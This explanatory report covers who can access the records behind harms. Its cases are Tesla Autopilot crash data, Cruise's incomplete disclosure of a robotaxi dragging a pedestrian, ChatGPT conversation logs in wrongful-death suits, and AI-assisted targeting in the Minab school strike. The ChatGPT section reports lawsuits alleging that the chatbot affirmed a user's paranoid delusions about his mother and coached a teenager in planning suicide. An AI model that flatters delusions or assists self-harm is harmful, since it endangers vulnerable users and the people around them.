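The snapshot and the other recovered data mattered because the victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Moore testified that the car's map marked the area as a restricted zone for automatic steering, yet Autopilot stayed on. The lawyers also said the log data would prove that the car's radar had detected the SUV from over 350 feet away. Tesla replied that the system was designed to respond to hazards in the car's lane, not to a vehicle parked outside it, and that McGee alone had caused the crash.

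In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla says the missing file turned the jury against it. Three witnesses testified only about the handling of the data. By Tesla's account, Bloom ruled that this evidence could not support punitive damages, because what Tesla did with the file after the crash had not injured anyone. But she let the victims' lawyers argue in closing that the evidence showed Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. One of the victims' experts told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. The expert was not on the jury, but her comment helps Tesla's argument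 for a new trial.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that filed a brief in July supporting Tesla.

### A record that helped Tesla

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight on instead of turning at a junction in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house. The crash killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in her front room. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the car's self-driving software was on.

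The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (15 July 2026) confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system than Autopilot. But data recovered from the car indicated that the driver had then overridden it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Without the data, investigators would have had to weigh the driver's word against Tesla's.

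Three days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, posted the pedal position and a speed of 73 mph from this record on social media, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Benavides Leon's family had to wait more than five years for the snapshot. Tesla may have become better at finding its files since 2019, but a manufacturer that holds the data can also publish what clears it and withhold the rest until a court orders its release. In Texas, at least, the NTSB could check Tesla's figures. Prosecutors had charged the driver with manslaughter two weeks before the agency's report, according to Covering Katy.

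The finding is preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined the probable cause. The data show how far the driver pressed the accelerator, but a driver who mistook it for the brake would leave the same record as one who meant to speed up. The manufacturer can also share the blame even when the driver overrode the system. McGee had his foot on the accelerator too, and the jury still held Tesla a third responsible, partly for how it had designed the system. Someone could similarly ask whether a car heading for a house should respond to a fully pressed accelerator.

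### Cruise and the second movement

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The empty robotaxi braked hard but ran into her and stopped with her underneath.

The car then moved again, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before its final stop. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over to avoid blocking traffic. One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not keep track of her. She survived with serious injuries.

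The car kept good records, but Cruise did not receive them all at once. Within minutes the car sent a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging. By early the next morning, staff had a 45-second video that included it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its response, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before or during that day's meetings with officials.

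| Agency | Video | What Cruise said |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator | Cruise tried to play the full video in a call on 3 October | Did not mention the dragging in the call, and left it out of the written report that followed |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | Disputed: the DMV says the video it saw on 3 October ended at the first stop, while Cruise says it played the full version. The DMV received a copy on 13 October | Did not mention the dragging on 3 October |
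| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides | Received on 19 October | Did not mention the dragging in a call on 3 October |

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to show officials the whole video, but that a poor internet connection probably kept some from seeing it properly. Cruise's staff assumed officials would see the dragging in the video, so nobody described it aloud. Senior managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the first impact. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them.

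Cruise paid for this inquiry, which is a reason for caution, although the findings were unflattering. The Justice Department later went further. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement like Boeing's. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and the Public Utilities Commission $112,500.

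Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than these fines, which were small for a company owned mainly by General Motors. The DMV suspended the permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned that November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The injured woman reached a private settlement, which the press reported was between $8 million and $12 million.

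A regulator with the full video on 3 October would have seen the second movement. Cruise's written report was accurate about the first impact, so an official who read only that would have had no reason to ask for more footage.

### What companies must report

NHTSA learns about crashes involving driverless cars and driver-assistance systems like Autopilot mainly through its Standing General Order, issued in 2021. A company must report a serious crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company therefore cannot leave out a crash because the software switched off, or the driver took over, just before impact.

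The order originally required a report on the most serious crashes within one day and an update within ten. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 replaced this with a single deadline of five days after the company learns of the crash. For driver-assistance systems, a crash must be reported if somebody dies or goes to hospital, if the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag inflates. A crash that only leaves a car needing a tow no longer has to be reported.

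Companies had complained about the paperwork, and five days gives them time to check their facts. But a regulator may also hear of a dangerous fault later. The change would probably not have affected what Cruise reported, since its staff knew about the dragging on the first morning.

NHTSA publishes the reports in a database that anyone can download. A family can use it to see whether a company has reported a crash and to look for similar ones. But companies can mark the description of the crash and the software version as confidential business information, and NHTSA then blacks them out. The order also requires companies to submit only a report, not the underlying data. NHTSA can demand that data in an investigation, but a family cannot.

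### Recorders in the car

Most new American cars have an event data recorder, a much simpler device than Tesla's snapshot system. Federal rules do not require a recorder, but they specify what any installed recorder must store. Traditionally, this has been speed, braking and accelerator use for about five seconds before a crash. NHTSA issued a rule in December 2024 to extend that period to 20 seconds in future cars. Manufacturers must also ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available, so outside experts can often retrieve the data without the manufacturer's help.

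The required data do not include whether a self-driving system was on. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee. Federal investigators can obtain them, but other people generally need the owner's consent or a court order. The law keeps insurers and the police from freely reading drivers' data, but it also means that a pedestrian's family has to ask the driver who hit their relative for the data, or go to court.

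United Nations Regulation No. 157 addresses the missing fact. It applies to cars that can keep their lane and control their speed without the driver watching the road, and it requires them to record when the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over and how the driver overrode it. An invented extract might look like this:

```
14 Mar 2026  18:02:40  SYSTEM ON
14 Mar 2026  18:20:05  SYSTEM ASKS DRIVER TO TAKE OVER
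14 Mar 2026  18:20:09  SYSTEM OFF, driver used steering wheel
14 Mar 2026  18:20:11  COLLISION DETECTED
```

The recorder must keep at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation treats as equivalent to six months of use, and overwrite the oldest first. It must survive a crash and resist tampering, and investigators must be able to read it through a standard connection. The driver in this example had four seconds to respond before taking the wheel and two more before the collision. A court could compare these times with the warning time that the regulation requires.

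This kind of log would not have replaced the Key Largo snapshot, because it can show that a driver pressed the accelerator but not what the radar detected or how the map classified the road. The regulation also does not cover systems like Autopilot that require the driver to keep watching the road, and it does not apply in the United States.

Families gain less from these rules than regulators do:

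| Record | Access for regulators | Access for families |
|---|---|---|
| Crash report to NHTSA | Full report, within five days for serious crashes | Public version, often with the description blacked out |
| US event data recorder | Through a federal investigation, the owner's consent or a court order | If they own the car, if the owner agrees or if a court orders it |
| UN recorder | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
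| Manufacturer's own file, such as Tesla's snapshot | On demand in an investigation | Usually through a lawsuit |

The UN regulation ensures that the record exists and that someone can read it, but lets each country decide who may read it. Courts in the European Union and the United States can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, but an order helps little if the company searches its indexes and reports that it has none.

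## ChatGPT conversation logs in wrongful-death cases

The Key Largo victims needed experts to recover a crash file that Tesla said it did not have. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, routinely stores users' conversations, so the parties in wrongful-death cases mostly argue about who may read them. One estate says OpenAI refused to give it a killer's full chat history. In a separate lawsuit brought by newspapers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, nearly all of them unrelated to the newspapers' claims.

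### What OpenAI stores

A stored conversation contains what the user typed and how ChatGPT replied. Account data show who the user is and when they logged in. OpenAI's software also scans chats for signs of violence and other misuse, and it creates internal safety flags that users never see. An invented example might look like this:

```
11 Jun 21:14:02  account 88213   CHAT     message and reply stored
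11 Jun 21:14:03  safety filter   FLAG     violent activity, score 0.93
12 Jun 10:05:41  reviewer 14     REVIEW   breaks usage policy: yes; tell police: no
12 Jun 10:06:03  reviewer 14     BAN      account closed
```

This user could read the chat and would notice the ban, but only OpenAI would know about the flag and that someone had considered calling the police and decided against it.

| Record | User | OpenAI | Families, police and regulators |
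|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes, until deleted | Some staff | With the user's login, OpenAI's agreement or a legal order |
| Account data | Partly | Some staff | With OpenAI's agreement or a legal order |
| Safety flags and reviews | No | Safety staff | With OpenAI's agreement or a legal order |

More people may read the chats than users expect. A proposed class action alleges that staff at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

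OpenAI says it permanently removes chats that users delete. A person planning violence could therefore erase the evidence, unless a court has ordered OpenAI to keep it.

### The Adams estate and the missing chats

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's paranoid delusions and directed them at his mother.

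The family could see part of the record because Soelberg had posted several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his chats. As Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (2025), the videos show ChatGPT telling him that he was not mentally ill and agreeing that people were conspiring against him. The public chats include no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself.

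In its complaint, the estate says OpenAI declined to provide the rest of the conversation logs and cited a separate confidentiality agreement, according to Dataconomy's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself* (2025). In a public statement, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and described its safety work but did not address the allegations. Outsiders cannot judge whether the agreement prevented disclosure without seeing it.

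The missing chats could help either side. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT never suggested Soelberg see a mental health professional, but nobody can establish that from videos he chose to make. The full history might contain such a suggestion, or something worse than anything in the videos.

The plaintiff in the Adams case is First County Bank, acting as her executor, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). Adams never used ChatGPT, so the bank did not inherit an account. Soelberg's estate would have a better claim to his chats, and it filed a separate federal suit later that month. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let that suit continue alongside the Adams case, which the state court had grouped with a dozen others, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked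 murder-suicide*. His ruling did not give either estate the chats.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025. His parents, who had the logs of his conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot coached him in planning his death. In their *First Amended Complaint*, Matthew and Maria Raine sue both for themselves and as their son's "successors-in-interest", meaning they have taken over his legal claims.

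The parents' original complaint says ChatGPT had become their son's "confidant and therapist". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, it also alleges that OpenAI documented the themes of his conversations with ChatGPT and could have stopped them or sent them to a human reviewer, but did neither.

OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same record, saying in its November 2025 answer that a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

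Both accounts of the chats could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give a dangerous reply on another occasion. Even a complete log cannot show what the boy would have done without the chatbot. But the Raines can check OpenAI's count and point to what it leaves out, which the Adams estate could not do when it sued.

### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2024, they asked for the chat logs related to their work so they could see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

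According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI held "tens of billions" of logs and could not easily search them. In a court objection, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. To find every chat that mentions The New York Times, it would first have to decompress billions of them.

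The two sides therefore negotiated a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then stripped the sample of details that could identify users. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that when this work was finished or nearly finished, OpenAI told the publishers it would not hand over the whole sample and suggested keyword searches instead. The publishers accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement, but OpenAI denied ever agreeing to release everything.

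OpenAI had a good argument that few of the conversations were relevant. The publishers themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations might contain their work, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. But a keyword search can miss an article that ChatGPT has paraphrased, and OpenAI would have run the search that determined what its opponents could see.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She said OpenAI had not shown that users' privacy was at risk, given that the logs were de-identified and a protective order limited their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision, as Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) reports. He also noted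 that users had sent their chats to OpenAI voluntarily.

Even then, the court may not have known about every relevant log. In February 2026, a judge told OpenAI to quickly clarify the scope and status of a newly alleged store of conversations (Whitford, *OpenAI faces possible expanded ChatGPT log production as US discovery closes*, 2026). The next month, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce tens of millions of logs and an executive's personal journal (Schliep, *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL*, 2026).

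Publishers could get strangers' chats when Adams's estate could not get her son's, partly because of timing. The publishers had been litigating for more than a year and a half, while the estate was describing a refusal that came before it sued. The safeguards also suit publishers better than families. Removing names has little effect on a study of how often ChatGPT copies articles, but Adams's estate needs one particular man's chats.

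### Flags that nobody outside OpenAI saw

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), confirmed that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and sent it for human review. Staff banned the account but did not tell the police, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

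| Date | Event | Who knew about the flag |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI flags and bans the account | OpenAI |
| 10 February 2026 | The shooting | OpenAI |
| After the shooting | OpenAI contacts Canadian police | OpenAI and the police |
| By 21 February 2026 | The press reports the flag | The public |

It is less clear how OpenAI reached its decision. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated what to do. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leadership refused. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that other suits blame the global affairs team and that OpenAI denies this. O'Leary's letter mentions no disagreement. A log of who recommended what and who made the final decision would settle much of this.

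The letter also does not describe how ChatGPT replied to Van Rootselaar. The provincial government asked for the chats, but OpenAI refused, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). The province sued in California that September. Survivors had already sued there, and OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss dozens of claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

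The chats later became part of the court file, and OpenAI asked the judge to keep them sealed. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely refused. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already revealed many of the conversations. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley ordered the chats released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. She allowed few other redactions, partly because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems are central to the case.

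A California woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that OpenAI deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but later failed to suspend his access or warn anyone named in his chats. Doe also says that a staff member reviewed the account the day after the flag. If that person restored his access, they overrode the machine's decision, and the court will want to know what reason they recorded.

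OpenAI treats threats of suicide differently. Around the time of the Raine suit, it said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. A family might therefore have to sue to learn that a user's conversations had been flagged.

### The case for privacy

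People tell ChatGPT things they might not tell anyone else. In its objection in the copyright case, OpenAI mentions intimate letters, immigration problems, personal finances and journalists' investigations. De-identification does not fully protect such chats, because someone who describes their job, town and divorce may be recognisable even without a name. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege", which would presumably protect these chats as the law protects conversations with a lawyer (VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*).

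Reporting more flagged users to the police would also harm people who never planned an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter scans 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. If it catches all 100 but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, it will also report about 10,000 innocent people. Any search for something so rare has this problem. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that low reporting thresholds would expose users to police investigations and encourage companies to monitor everything people write. Geist would instead require companies to publish their rules for contacting the police and report each year how often they do so.

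Human review would remove many of the false alarms. In the Tumbler Ridge case, staff had reviewed the account, and the plaintiffs object to what happened after that review. OpenAI has partly accepted the criticism. O'Leary wrote that the company's criteria no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would refer the same account to the police if it were discovered today.

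Families can reply that requesting one dead person's chats is a much smaller intrusion than the one Wang ordered. They can also argue that OpenAI relied on Raine's full chat history when that helped its defence. A victim such as Adams never agreed to ChatGPT's terms and could not have known what it was telling her son about her.

OpenAI has made different arguments about privacy in different lawsuits. It told the New York court that releasing users' chats would invade their privacy. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company sought to dismiss a privacy suit by arguing that the user had accepted terms under which prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". The arguments are compatible, since a user can agree to some disclosures without agreeing to all of them, but they make it harder to treat privacy as an absolute reason for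 refusing a family's request for chat logs.

Other people's privacy is a better reason. Soelberg's chats concern his mother, a friend and others he suspected. He also published only some of the chats, and may have wanted to keep the rest private.

### Access after a death

One compromise is to let the dead user's executor read the chats. US law already allows something similar for email. The federal Stored Communications Act limits when providers can disclose users' messages, but in *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the Act allowed Yahoo to give a dead man's emails to his estate's representatives. The Act did not require Yahoo to do so.

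A model law on digital assets has filled part of this gap. It gives priority first to instructions a person left through a provider's online tool, then to their will, then to the provider's terms of service. According to the personal website veda.ng, OpenAI has no such tool, and a will allowing an executor to read someone's Gmail would not by itself give the executor access to their ChatGPT account. Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide* reports that Ars Technica found no clear OpenAI policy on what happens to users' data after they die.

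Corley's December ruling may help executors obtain chat logs. OpenAI had invoked the Stored Communications Act, and she found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. She did not rule that the Act never applies, but other judges may ask OpenAI for a better argument. Executor access would still not help most victims' families, because the executor represents the user. In a murder case, the user's estate may have good reason to withhold the chats from the victim's estate.

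A judge could help those families by appointing a neutral examiner to read the whole chat history and give both sides the relevant parts, with private details about other people removed. The examiner should also see the safety flags and staff reviews, which even the user's executor would not find in the chats.

In April 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the country's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (Narcity, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). The institute can learn from protocols what staff were supposed to do, but not what they did with a particular account. Solomon had also said that OpenAI would review its past flags under the new criteria, but an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

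A death could also trigger a duty to preserve the record, since these measures all depend on it. Once the police or an estate notified OpenAI, the company would have to keep the person's chats, account data and safety flags until a judge decided who could read them. The Tumbler Ridge case suggests that OpenAI can find a person's accounts once it has their name.

This would be far less intrusive than the order in the copyright case, which temporarily made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, with exceptions for some business customers. OpenAI says it still holds some of the data from April to September 2025, and that only a small, audited legal and security team can open it. The same kind of locked storage could hold one dead person's records, though it could not recover chats the person had deleted months earlier.

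## The Minab school strike and classified targeting records

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Unnamed US officials have told reporters that American forces hit the school by mistake, because a military database still listed the building as part of a naval base. The records of this strike are military secrets, unlike OpenAI's chat logs, which a judge could order released. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not published its investigation on 26 November.

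### From a database entry to a commander's approval

The US military chooses many of its targets years before a war. Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* describes the early steps, drawing on a former senior defence official. The New York Times (2026) and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describe the later steps.

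1. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images, enter a building in a database as a possible target. Several people review the entry at this stage, but perhaps nobody looks at it again until someone considers a strike.
2. Military planners draw up a target list using the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir that combines surveillance and other intelligence. They can rank the targets by distance or by the chance of destroying them, and can use AI tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude.
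3. Officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, check what the agencies have sent. If the DIA's data are old, intelligence officers are expected to update them from newer images.
4. A commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian buildings. The commander can also order target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind the entry, but this is optional.

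The official targeting database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. It is unclear exactly how Maven draws on MIDB.

The military also keeps a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. A former Pentagon worker told TribLive that the list was known to be out of date, and that work to update it stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible. Central Command's spokesman denied reports that only one person there was assigned to this work, but gave no other details.

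### What the records showed about the school

The school building was once part of a base used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The evidence that it had changed comes from satellite images, which anyone can check, and from accounts of American records in press reports about an unpublished investigation.

| Date | What the record showed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base shared a compound | Satellite images |
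| By 2016 | A fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance | Satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school | Press reports on the investigation |
| Later years | Several reviews of the site did not update the database | Press reports on the investigation |
| Before the strike | Warnings that the intelligence was old and needed checking | Three unnamed sources, speaking to CNN |

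The New York Times also found images showing that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reported that the school had a public website.

The analyst wrote the 2019 note in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the targeting database. An invented example shows the problem:

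```
INTELLIGENCE TOOL     site 4471   2019   note: appears to be a school
TARGETING DATABASE    site 4471   type: naval facility   status: valid target
```

Even if both records were complete and properly dated, a planner who opened only the second would see a naval facility. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the targeting database, according to The Decoder. To use an audit trail spread across systems like these, a person must know that every part exists and have permission to open it.

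The later reviews are harder to explain. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, roughly three years after the fence went up, and should have shown a separate school. The age of the imagery alone would therefore not explain the mistake. Reviewers either didn't look closely or didn't change the label.

Planners may have had one more chance to catch the error. According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the platform used to develop targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence. Senior officials received messages saying the material "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Two of the three sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", to avoid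 delaying the target lists at the start of the war. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's questions about this.

If the account is accurate, this was an override, and a log of it could show who dismissed the warning, whether it concerned the school or a whole batch of targets, and what reason the person gave. No such log is public, and the word "expediency" comes from CNN's sources. Much of the intelligence on Iran was reportedly old, so the same warning may have appeared on many targets, and dismissing it could have become as routine as the cabinet overrides at Vanderbilt. That would help explain why commanders ignored the warning, but it would also mean that much of the list needed checking.

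The military has made a similar mistake without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because there were too few staff for the workload.

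### How many people died

Early counts were confused, partly because many bodies could be identified only by DNA. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has published the most detailed list. A fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council published its own count in September.

| Source of the count | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as cited by CNN | 182 | 168 |
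| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor revised an earlier total of 168. Some reports had used that number for all the dead and others for the children alone, which may explain the highest count. The prosecutor's figure includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars at first confirmed only 152 deaths because it requires independent sources for names that a government supplies. Its current list includes all 157 names. The lower figures are better supported than the early ones, though American officials have not published their own count.

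### Old data, trust in Maven and speed

The first officials to discuss the investigation mostly blamed people, telling The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign, who said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Semafor suggested that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than the current system. Some targeting experts therefore want more automation, such as a program that compares each target with Google Maps and sends mismatches to a person.

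Bloomberg later described a larger role for AI. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, the kind of automation bias studied in Allegheny County. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. A summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Bloomberg* (2026), also lists late updates to satellite images among the causes.

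These accounts are compatible. The wrong label came from a database that people maintained, and Maven passed the label on. But a recommendation from a new system can make an old entry look recently checked.

Speed is a separate concern. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, and "the consequence is that mistakes will be made". Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up existing errors. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards.

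Making target lists faster does not by itself force anyone to check them less. If comparing a target with recent images took half an hour, checking a thousand targets would take 500 hours, which 63 analysts could finish in one eight-hour day. The two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with military commands, and the administration had spent weeks planning the war. On these figures, commanders could have used the time Maven saved to check the list. But this estimate may be optimistic. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said he could barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

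Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

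Both companies have an interest in these answers, but the evidence published so far contradicts neither. Amodei's answer also suggests that a supplier may be unable to find out what its own model did on a military network. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he also believed a person had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it does not establish how long the person looked at the target or whether a warning was on the screen.

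### The investigation

Official statements have been brief. On 7 March, President Trump said the strike "was done by Iran". According to Lowell, an early CIA assessment suggested that the missile was not American, because its fins seemed too low for a Tomahawk cruise missile. The CIA realised within 24 hours that this was wrong. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Airwars did not count this as an official admission of causing civilian harm.

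The US military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the missile hit its intended target. For the Minab strike, they were finished within a week and indicated that the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. According to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, which is based on three unnamed sources, nobody had ordered that stage as of early July. The sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance.

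The Pentagon instead relied on a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Michigan Public (2026) reported that investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. The general submitted a report in April. Cohen's sources said Central Command then "locked down" the interviews, so only a handful of officers could read them. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran therefore could not learn from them.

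Officials and CNN's sources explain these decisions differently:

| Decision | Explanation from an unnamed US official | Explanation from CNN's sources |
|---|---|---|
| No third-stage review | The formal investigation replaced it, and had to be independent of the agencies involved | The Pentagon was in "damage control", and leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassing DIA assessment |
| No release after April | The failures went back years and needed further examination | A separate US official said Hegseth and Cooper, under White House pressure to show that the war had gone well, resisted sharing information about it with other parts of the military and the intelligence agencies |

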